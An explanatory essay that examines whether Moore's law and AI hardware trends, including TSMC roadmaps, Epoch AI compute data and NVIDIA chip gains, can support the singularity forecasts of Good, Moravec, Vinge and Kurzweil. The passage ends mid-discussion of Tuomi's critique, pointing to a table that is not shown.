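# Can Moore's law carry the growth of intelligence that singularity scenarios need?

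## What is the argument from Moore's law to a singularity?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and their wiring. The singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast for people to follow or foresee. Several writers, most prominently the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, have argued from Moore's law to a singularity. They reason that computing power grows exponentially and that intelligence depends on computing power, so intelligence will soon grow far beyond its present level, in machines, in people, or in some combination of the two.

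Many people use "Moore's law" for any steady improvement in computers. The narrow meaning, growth in the number of transistors per chip, is worth keeping because several curves in the singularity literature show something else.

### What Moore observed

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor; he later co-founded Intel. His paper *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) describes how the cost of each component depends on how many a chip holds. The cost is high on a chip with few components, because the silicon and the package cost about the same however few they hold. It is also high on a chip with very many, because defects ruin a larger share of the output. Each component costs least at some number in between. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, found that it had roughly doubled every year, and saw no reason why the pace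 should change for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. He had drawn the trend line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

The forecast held up. Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three factors. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had increased the density of components about 32 times. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that used less of the surface for insulation and wiring. Designers had nearly exhausted this last source, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from it. Growth would then depend on larger chips and finer lines alone, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by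 the end of the 1970s.

Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, named the law. The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months comes from David House, another Intel executive, who was estimating chip performance, not the number of transistors.

A worked series gives a feel for the arithmetic. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at N₀ × 2^(t/T). The Los Angeles Times (2015), in *Silicon Valley's foundation stone*, gives about 60 as the number of components that fitted on a chip in 1965, at least in the laboratory. Doubling that number every year until 1975 and every two years afterwards produces this:

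| Year | Doublings since 1965 | Components per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0 | 60 |
| 1970 | 5 | 1,920 |
| 1975 | 10 | 61,440 |
| 1985 | 15 | about 2 million |
| 1995 | 20 | about 63 million |
| 2005 | 25 | about 2 billion |
| 2015 | 30 | about 64 billion |

Each doubling adds about as many components as all the earlier ones together, and thirty doublings multiply the starting number by about a billion. The values in the table are calculated, not counted from real chips. The Computer History Museum puts a 1995 Intel Pentium processor at nearly 5 million transistors, far below the table's 63 million, partly because processors are less dense than the memory chips that Moore had included. Moore's law describes the rate of growth, so a type of chip that starts with fewer components can still double its count on schedule.

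### Density, speed, energy and price

The name "Moore's law" has come to cover four quantities because they all improved together for some decades. They are still distinct, and more transistors do not by themselves make a computer faster or cheaper. Transistor density is the number of transistors on a given area of silicon. Clock speed is the number of times per second that the chip's circuits step forward together. Energy efficiency is the amount of computing per unit of energy. Engineers often give it in FLOP per joule, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation.

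They moved together because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM worked out in 1974. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length. Twice as many transistors now fit on the same area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half. Each transistor also needs only 0.7 of the voltage, has 0.7 of the capacitance and can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, again about a half. With twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, the chip does about 2.8 times the computing, yet it gives off the same heat as before and needs no better cooling. Moore had already noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit allows higher speed for the same power per unit area.

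This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the dimensions, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy of each switching operation to only 0.7 of its old value, instead of about a third. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore produces 40 per cent more heat at the same clock speed. Clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz (billions of steps per second) as a result, but density kept rising, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to build more processors working side by side.

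In remarks that Edge published as *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimated that chips carry twice as many transistors every two years and that these also run twice as fast, so computing power quadruples in two years and doubles in one. By his account, half of that growth comes from clock speed. A forecast based on this estimate therefore depends on clock speeds as well as transistor counts.

Price-performance can rise without any change in density, for example when a manufacturer designs a chip for one kind of calculation or spreads its costs over more units. Its record also goes back much further, because people bought calculating machines long before there were transistors. Moravec and Kurzweil mostly use this longer record.

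### From Good to Kurzweil

The oldest version of the argument predates Moore's article. I. J. Good, a British statistician, drafted his paper in 1963 and revised it in May 1964. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now means any growth of machine intelligence that accelerates because more intelligent machines design their successors.

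Good warned his readers that he would not refer to transistors, but he did make some estimates about hardware. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and guessed that simulating all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each would cost about a hundred billion dollars. These figures concern the price and date of the first machine. His reasoning about what follows uses no doubling time and requires only one sufficiently able machine, however it is built. His one assumption about what resources buy was that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would make it ultraintelligent.

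Moravec, who worked on robot vision, connected the argument to hardware. As a student in the early 1970s, he had concluded that computers were hopelessly underpowered. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought they were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. People have disagreed ever since about whether hardware or ideas limit progress.

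In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. He estimated the computing power needed to match a brain by starting with the retina, nerve tissue whose function engineers can imitate. The retina makes about ten million detections of edges and motion per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. As a check, he rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about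 that fraction of his brainpower to chess.

Moravec then plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought from 1900 to 1997, using data from mechanical calculators, electromechanical machines, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. It grew a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and even faster after that. If the trend continued, cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the mid-1980s he expected a tenth of that power, in a $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised his target to ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, but still arrived at about 2030 because newer data showed costs falling faster.

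The best-known statement of the singularity is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that become "awake", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces close enough to make their users superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought the first three depended largely on better hardware, and he based his forecast largely on how steadily hardware had been improving. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He took his account of what would happen next from Good.

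Vinge also described how he might be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would equal the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the time might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge thought that hardware performance might then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and the runaway would never start.

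Kurzweil brought the argument to a wide public with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His evidence from hardware is the price-performance curve, which tracks computing power per dollar. In remarks transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he says he used this record in 1999 to predict human-level machine intelligence by 2029. The NZ Herald describes him presenting a graph of 85 years of growth in computing power per dollar as the reason the Singularity was only 20 years away. He regards chips as the fifth technology to carry the trend. He expects a sixth to take over, based on a general theory of history he calls the law of accelerating returns.

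Kurzweil has kept to two dated forecasts. For 2029, he predicts that a machine will pass a valid Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and cannot tell which is which. For 2045, he predicts the Singularity, which he associates with a billionfold increase, though not always in the same quantity. Explaining his 2005 book, he wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, people multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The publisher's text for his 2024 book describes a millionfold gain by 2045 through a direct connection between brains and AI. In a 2013 interview for the Computer History Museum, the billion refers to hardware alone, with computers becoming a billion times more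 powerful within 25 years.

The hardware version of the argument is the easiest to compare with Moore's law. Kurzweil forecasts a billionfold gain in price-performance over 25 years, which takes about thirty doublings, or one every ten months. At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, transistor counts would double twelve and a half times in 25 years, growing by a factor of about 5,800. Kurzweil's forecast therefore requires price-performance to improve far faster than transistor counts do.

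The choice of 2045 is also less exact than it sounds. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that nothing in particular seems to happen when hardware reaches a billion times human intelligence. The figure might serve as an upper bound, meaning that something disruptive should have happened by the time hardware reaches that level. Some people in the industry now think something disruptive has already happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, though he described it as one continuous exponential without a decisive tipping point.

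### Whose intelligence grows

These writers mean different things by greater intelligence. In the broad sense, cognitive augmentation is any increase in the ability to think and solve problems, and computing power could produce it in three ways.

Machines could do the thinking themselves, leaving human brains unchanged, as in Good's and Moravec's arguments. Computers could also remain tools that help people think. Good expected close partnerships of people and machines to produce the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed, and he cited a colleague's idea of the computer as a mathematician's "rough paper". Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans, and he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation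 could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Finally, devices could be joined to the brain so that a person's own thinking runs partly on hardware, as in Kurzweil's forecast for 2045.

Success on one route is not necessarily evidence of progress on another. A program that proves a new theorem is a success on the machine route, but it provides little evidence about whether a mathematician who uses it thinks better, and none about implants.

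### The four premises

Put in a form that people can test, the argument from Moore's law has four premises:

1. Computing power keeps growing exponentially through progress in chips.
2. The capability of computing systems grows with it at a useful rate.
3. The gain reaches human minds, or it feeds back into faster technical progress.
4. Physical limits lie far above the level of the human brain.

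If all four premises hold for long enough, intelligence far beyond today's follows, and the doubling time gives a rough date. Good's argument doesn't rely on the premise about chips. It requires a first machine of sufficient ability, a strong form of the feedback, and room to grow. An end to Moore's law would therefore upset the dates that Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil predicted, but it might not undermine Good's argument.

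The words "through progress in chips" are an important part of the opening premise, because the world's computing power also grows when companies buy more chips. That growth lasts only as long as their budgets keep growing. A test of the premise has to separate computing power per dollar from total spending.

Whether faster hardware improves capability at "a useful rate" depends on how capability scales with computing power. If capability rises with the logarithm of computing power, each doubling of computing adds the same amount, so exponential growth in hardware yields only linear growth in capability. If capability instead rises as a power of computing, say the power 0.1, it grows exponentially, but doubling it takes ten doublings of computing, or twenty years at Moore's pace. Neither relationship can be safely assumed without an agreed scale for capability, which has no natural unit.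 There may also be gains that more speed cannot produce at all. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight.

The premise about where the gain goes can be met in either of two ways. The extra capability could end up in people, through tools or implants, or it could go into research, above all into designing better chips and programs, which would shorten the doubling time. In some versions, machines that think twice as fast halve the time to the next doubling. If the gain went to neither people nor research, the world would have very powerful computers but roughly the same rate of progress as before.

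Physical limits determine how many doublings remain. If the laws of nature allow a machine a thousand times as powerful as a brain, computing power can double ten times beyond the human level, which would take twenty years at Moore's pace. If they allow a machine a million times as powerful, it can double twenty times, which would take forty years. Kurzweil accepts that the growth must end, but he calculates that the limit is trillions of times higher than the Singularity requires.

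## How much of AI's computing growth comes from Moore's law?

The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a statistics page that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, gives a factor of only 1.4 a year. AI companies make up most of the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer. Chips have also become much faster at the arithmetic that AI requires, though mostly for reasons other than smaller transistors.

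### How fast transistors are shrinking

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's AI chips, publishes its plans several years ahead. Its N2 node, or generation of manufacturing technology, was due to enter volume production in late 2025, and A14 is to follow in 2028. TSMC (2025) promises that A14 will have more than 20 per cent higher logic density (the transistor density of the circuits that calculate) than N2, and will offer up to 15 per cent more speed at the same power or use up to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. TSMC (2026) has also announced A13 for 2029, a version of A14 that needs 6 per cent less area for the same circuits.

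| Step | Density gain on TSMC's roadmap | Gain at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| N2 to A14 (2025 to 2028) | about 1.2× | 2.8× |
| N2 to A13 (2025 to 2029) | about 1.3× | 4× |

The roadmap implies density growth of 6 or 7 per cent a year, so density would take ten or eleven years to double. TSMC's other nodes do not raise that rate much. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists A16, a node for AI chips that supplies power through the back of the silicon, with a density gain of 7 to 10 per cent over an improved N2. TSMC now expects volume production of A16 in 2027, a year later than planned.

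Manufacturers can also fit more transistors on a chip by making it larger, as they did in Moore's day, but there is little room left for this. A lithography machine prints chips through a mask, or reticle, of limited size. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out that NVIDIA's chips had often come close to this limit before the company began joining two of them in one package in 2024. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many calculations at the same time, and most AI runs on GPUs.)

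TSMC's largest packages now cover 5.5 times the area of a reticle, and in 2028 it plans to produce packages that cover 14 times the area of a reticle, with about ten large computing chips and twenty stacks of memory. Package area would then grow 2.5-fold in two years, faster than Moore's law. But a package with ten chips needs roughly ten chips' worth of silicon, so the extra transistors are not cheap in the way Moore's law requires.

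Memory cells have almost stopped shrinking. A processor keeps the data it needs immediately in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the same chip as the logic. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that a one-bit cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's N3E node, the same as on the older N5 node. The newer N2 node fits 38.1 megabits into a square millimetre, against 32 for the N5 generation, according to Lammers in Semiconductor Digest. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, says the cell stayed the same size and the gain came from smaller circuits around it. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had earlier reported that the cell shrank to about 0.0175 square micrometres. Either way, memory density rose by only 19 per cent in the roughly five years between N5 and N2, while Moore's pace would have multiplied it by 5.7.

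A new transistor design could bring back faster growth. *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*, from More Than Moore, describes an IBM process that stacks transistors on top of one another. IBM claims 50 per cent scaling of logic area and 40 per cent for SRAM. If that means the same logic fits in half the area, this one step would double logic density. But every node on TSMC's roadmap to 2029 still uses a single layer of transistors, and a research process is little evidence of what stacked transistors would cost in mass production.

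### What a transistor costs

For decades, cost was the more important half of Moore's law. The economist Flamm calculates that the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year while each new node halved the area of a circuit.

This decline seems to have stopped around 2012. Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor would no longer fall after the 28-nanometre node. His company develops an alternative to shrinking transistors, so he had an interest in the conclusion. But Milind Shah of Google, which buys chips in large numbers, also reported at an engineering conference in 2023 that the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's data show that 100 million gates (small logic circuits) cost slightly more than in 2012.

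The cost per transistor may be rising at the newest nodes. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to manufacture at N5 and will cost roughly $11 at A16. These estimates come from a consultancy's private model, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the dollar amounts.

Reported prices for wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, allow a rough check. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* gives a rumoured price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer and warns that TSMC doesn't comment on prices. PhoneArena reports that N2 wafers will cost only 10 to 20 per cent more than the previous generation, not 50 per cent more as others had expected. Tom's Hardware puts the gain in transistor density from N3E to N2 at 15 per cent. The price per transistor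 would then fall by about 4 per cent if wafer prices rose by 10 per cent, rise by about 4 per cent if they rose by 20 per cent, and rise by about 30 per cent if they rose by 50 per cent. None of these rumoured increases is consistent with the rate at which transistor prices used to fall.

### Faster chips, more chips, longer runs

Training compute, the total number of FLOP used to train a model, depends on how fast each chip is, how many chips the developer uses and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI estimated the growth trend in each from the largest models published since 2018. Because the three quantities multiply, their logarithms add, so each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

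| Factor | Growth per year | 80% range | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65× | | 1.294 | 100% |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. The combined growth of 3.65 times a year is somewhat lower than the 4.17 times that Epoch AI measured directly, because developers don't publish all three numbers for every model. For models with all three, the product grows 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct measurement. The split also depends slightly on which models are included. Among the five largest at any time, the number of chips accounts for about 48 per cent of the growth. A fourth factor, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that developers achieve in practice, may have improved by about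 10 per cent a year, but Epoch had this figure for only 22 models and left it out.

A chip's speed at AI calculations depends on much besides its transistor count. The chips that developers use for training have become faster by a factor of 1.41 a year, which doubles their speed every two years. This is the same pace as Moore's law, but the match does not show that Moore's law supplies about a quarter of the growth in training compute.

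### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

A third of the growth came from longer training runs, and there is little room to lengthen them further. If a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, a longer run must start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. At some point, the extra training time improves the model less than waiting for better algorithms and chips would.

That point depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. Suppose that together they improve by a factor of G each year. A run of L years uses L years of computing, but the technology it starts with is G^L times worse than what is available when it ends. Its value is therefore proportional to L/G^L, which is highest when L equals 1/ln G. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. G is then about 4.05, and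 the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch's estimate. By this formula, a two-year run would achieve less than half as much as an 8.6-month run, and a three-month run about two thirds as much.

Epoch estimates that the limit on the length of a training run is between 6 and 14 months. The range is wide mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain, and faster progress makes the optimal run shorter. Since 2020, the duration of the largest language-model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a plausible range from August 2025 to September 2029.

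If training time stops growing while the other two factors continue, training compute will grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.65-fold. Developers could make up the difference by increasing the number of chips in a run 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.69-fold, but their spending would have to rise with the number of chips.

### How chips became a thousand times faster

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, breaks down where the speed of AI chips came from. Its chart begins with the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. Dally calls this a thousandfold gain in ten years. The magazine IEEE Spectrum named the trend Huang's law, after NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* on NVIDIA's website. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends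 the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion operations per second.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger die area | not listed | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The largest gain came from using less precise numbers. The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers, and the H100 can use 8-bit ones. Multiplying shorter numbers takes far less circuitry and energy. In Dally's figures for one older manufacturing process, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and an 8-bit one takes 0.2, while the 32-bit multiplier occupies about twelve times the area. AI models tolerate the lost precision well because their results depend on adding together very many rough values.

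The gain from complex instructions comes from cutting overhead. Before a processor calculates anything, it must fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. One simple multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead uses twenty times as much energy as the calculation. Later chips have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. For the most efficient of these, the overhead uses only 16 per cent as much energy as the calculation.

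Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's chips can do this, doubling their peak speed, but only for models in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero.

NVIDIA's move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing contributed a factor of 2.5 to the thousandfold gain, or 13 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. That factor amounts to growth of less than 10 per cent a year.

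The factor of 2.5 probably understates the role of Moore's law. Instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers need many multipliers working side by side, and designers could not have fitted these additional circuits on the chip without more transistors. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the chip in the K20X has about 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, an elevenfold increase. The factor of 2.5 probably measures how much a better process improves a given design, and so leaves out what designers did with the extra transistors.

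The number of transistors grew elevenfold in ten years, well short of the 32-fold growth that Moore's law would have given. Speed grew a thousandfold, which leaves a factor of about 90 that more transistors can't explain. Engineers achieved the rest by getting more calculations out of each transistor.

By these two ways of counting, Moore's law accounts for roughly 7 to 19 per cent of the growth in training compute, so even the higher figure leaves about four fifths to other sources. The process factor of 2.5 corresponds to growth of about 9.6 per cent a year, and the transistor count to about 27 per cent. Dividing their logarithms, 0.092 and 0.242, by the total of 1.294 in Epoch's split gives the two shares. The calculation is rough, because Dally's period begins six years before Epoch's and his figures are for running models, not training them. The higher figure is also generous to Moore's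 law, because it includes transistors that NVIDIA gained by making the chip larger and more expensive.

Peak figures like Dally's also exaggerate progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law compares 16-bit calculations on older chips with less precise 4-bit calculations on newer ones. They found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chips grew by 62 per cent a year, doubling every 1.43 years. This is about half the progress that Huang's law implies. Speed on 64-bit numbers, which precise scientific simulations need but AI does not, took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. The rate at which a chip can fetch data from its main memory doubled only about every 3.3 years, so many tasks cannot use the full speed of the faster circuits.

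### Gains that can't be repeated

Several items in Dally's list can add little more speed. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, for example, took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. A 4-bit number already has only 16 possible values. On NVIDIA's recent chips, each halving doubles the peak speed, so even a model that worked entirely with 1-bit numbers would gain only another factor of four. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains of this kind can continue.

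Complex instructions are nearer still to their limit. Once overhead is down to 16 per cent of the useful work, eliminating it completely would improve efficiency by a factor of just 1.16. Sparsity has more potential, because chips could exploit models in which far more than half the values are zero, provided that the models still work. Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to yield another factor of ten in efficiency. That would be a large gain, but it is small beside the 1,250-fold improvement in efficiency that he reports for the previous twelve years. (Energy efficiency also has a physical ceiling, which matters more over longer periods.)

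In the most recent step, from the H100 to the B200, peak speed rose fivefold. By Dally's figures, a factor of two came from halving the number of bits per number, another two from using twice the silicon, and only 1.2 from the better manufacturing process.

### What would be left if spending stopped rising

Price-performance is the best measure of how much computing could still grow on a fixed budget. Epoch AI finds that price-performance in constant dollars rose by about 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Moore's law. Epoch multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so a chip does not score higher just for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

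Three years is a short period, though, and progress was uneven. Price-performance grew by only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The figures also use peak speeds from specification sheets and the prices buyers pay, which include NVIDIA's high profit margins. Google's TPU v6e chip provides about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average purchase in late 2025, partly because Google pays only what its manufacturing partners charge. If competition forced NVIDIA to cut its margins, price-performance would jump without any progress in chips, but only once. For a longer period, Epoch AI uses a lower rate of 35 per cent a year.

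Spending on AI chips has grown much faster than the computing power that a dollar buys. Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip add up to about $3.8 billion in sales in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase. Over the same period, computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and larger budgets account for three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

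The figures for training runs are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Training compute grows fivefold, so compute per dollar grows 1.43-fold, close to the estimates of price-performance. Spending then accounts for 78 per cent of the growth, a larger share than the 41 per cent for the number of chips in Epoch's other split, because longer runs and more expensive chips also add to spending. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest runs will take up a growing share of the world's AI chips, which can't continue for long.

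The next table compares what each source of growth would deliver over ten years if its present rate held.

| What continues | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute as since 2020 | 5× | 5 months | about 10 million× |
| Faster chips and more of them, but no longer runs | 2.4× | 10 months | about 6,000× |
| Fixed budget, price-performance as since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 54× |
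| Fixed budget, the lower rate for price-performance | 1.35× | 2.3 years | 20× |
| Logic density on TSMC's roadmap | 1.07× | 10 years | 2× |

On a fixed budget, training compute would therefore still grow, but by 35 to 49 per cent a year instead of 400 per cent. At the present rate, it grows as much in one year as it would in four or five years on a fixed budget.

Budgets will have to level off eventually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of computing for a current frontier training run at about $500 million and warns that companies may cut back sharply if their investments don't bring in revenue. If that cost rose 3.5-fold every year, a single run would cost about $260 billion after five years and more than $3 trillion after seven, roughly a tenth of US yearly output. The supply of electricity and materials for data centres may limit growth sooner. In *Forecasting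 AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used OpenAI's own spending forecasts to project its computing power, and found that growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

The remaining growth in price-performance may also depend on AI spending. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion to build at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. He argues that AI companies are the first large group of customers willing to pay more for each transistor, and that without them progress at the newest nodes would have slowed drastically. If he is right, a fall in AI budgets would reduce chip purchases and delay better chips.

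Kurzweil's billionfold gain in 25 years would require price-performance to double every ten months. Total computing power could grow that fast for a time, as long as buyers kept increasing the number of chips. But price-performance has been doubling every 1.7 years, which gives a factor of about 21,000 over 25 years. A billionfold gain would take just over half a century, even if engineers sustained that rate by finding new sources of improvement to replace the ones they have used up.

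## Does Moore's law continue by itself?

Another half century of growth would need new sources of improvement, and people disagree about whether these will arrive by themselves. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely independently of human choices and shapes society. If this is true of computing, the doublings will continue whatever companies and governments decide. If the doublings instead depend on research that somebody has to pay for, forecasting computing power also requires forecasting research budgets. The history of the chip industry mostly supports the second view, because companies kept up the pace by putting more and more research into each doubling.

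### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made the best-known case that the trend continues by itself. He plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Five technologies follow one another along the curve: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and chips. Each improved until engineers had exhausted its potential, and then the next took over. By his figures, the time it took speed per dollar to double also fell, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and one year by 2001.

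Kurzweil attributes the continued improvement of computing to feedback. Engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones, so each generation of tools speeds up work on the next. Money provides another feedback loop. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he says that people put more resources into a technology as its price-performance improves, and that this is why the growth rate itself rises. His law of accelerating returns therefore assumes that improvement will keep attracting the money needed for further improvement.

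Money also helps one technology replace another. Kurzweil argues that as a technology matures, research funds move to possible successors, and the eventual winner is usually already used in a small market. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller, and by then transistors were well established in portable radios. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, with three-dimensional computing following as the sixth computing technology. In remarks from about 2002, he thought the change was ten or fifteen years away.

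The law of accelerating returns would be in doubt if there were a long gap between one technology stalling and the next replacing it, or if the doubling time grew longer. The price-performance of AI chips now takes about two years to double, while Kurzweil reported a doubling time of one year for 2001. The growth is still exponential, but it has not accelerated as he predicted. The sixth technology is also late. Manufacturers stack memory in many layers, but TSMC's roadmap still doesn't include stacked logic.

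The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked in *Postscript Re* whether trends like Kurzweil's merely connect arbitrarily chosen points. Kurzweil's list of famous machines is open to this objection because computers often become famous for being unusually fast or cheap for their time. His curve may be a fair record of the best machines, but it probably makes progress look smoother than it was for ordinary buyers.

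### How steady the doubling has been

Historians of technology tend to reject technological determinism and stress how users, companies and governments shape what engineers build. Paul Ceruzzi, a historian at the Smithsonian Institution, argued in 2005 that Moore's law was an exception that supported determinism, because chip density had grown exponentially for over forty years through great changes in politics and the economy. The website of a futurist conference, *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), likewise described progress in computing as "independent of economic recession".

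This argument requires a steady record, but Ilkka Tuomi's 2002 paper *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* disputes that the record is steady. Tuomi fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's processors and found that the count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and only every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The count then jumped because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. One version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and the next, a couple of months later, had 19 million.

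Over the whole period, though, Moore's law held up well. In Tuomi's own figures, the transistor count rises from 2,250 in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or about one every two years. He shows that the pace varied a great deal, but not that the long-run average was wrong.

Tuomi also disputed the popular claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. He used estimates of quality-adjusted prices, which account for newer computers doing more than older ones. But he made an error when converting yearly price falls to halving times. He seems to have treated a 41 per cent fall in price as if a dollar then bought 41 per cent more computing, when it buys 69 per cent more. The last column of the table corrects this.

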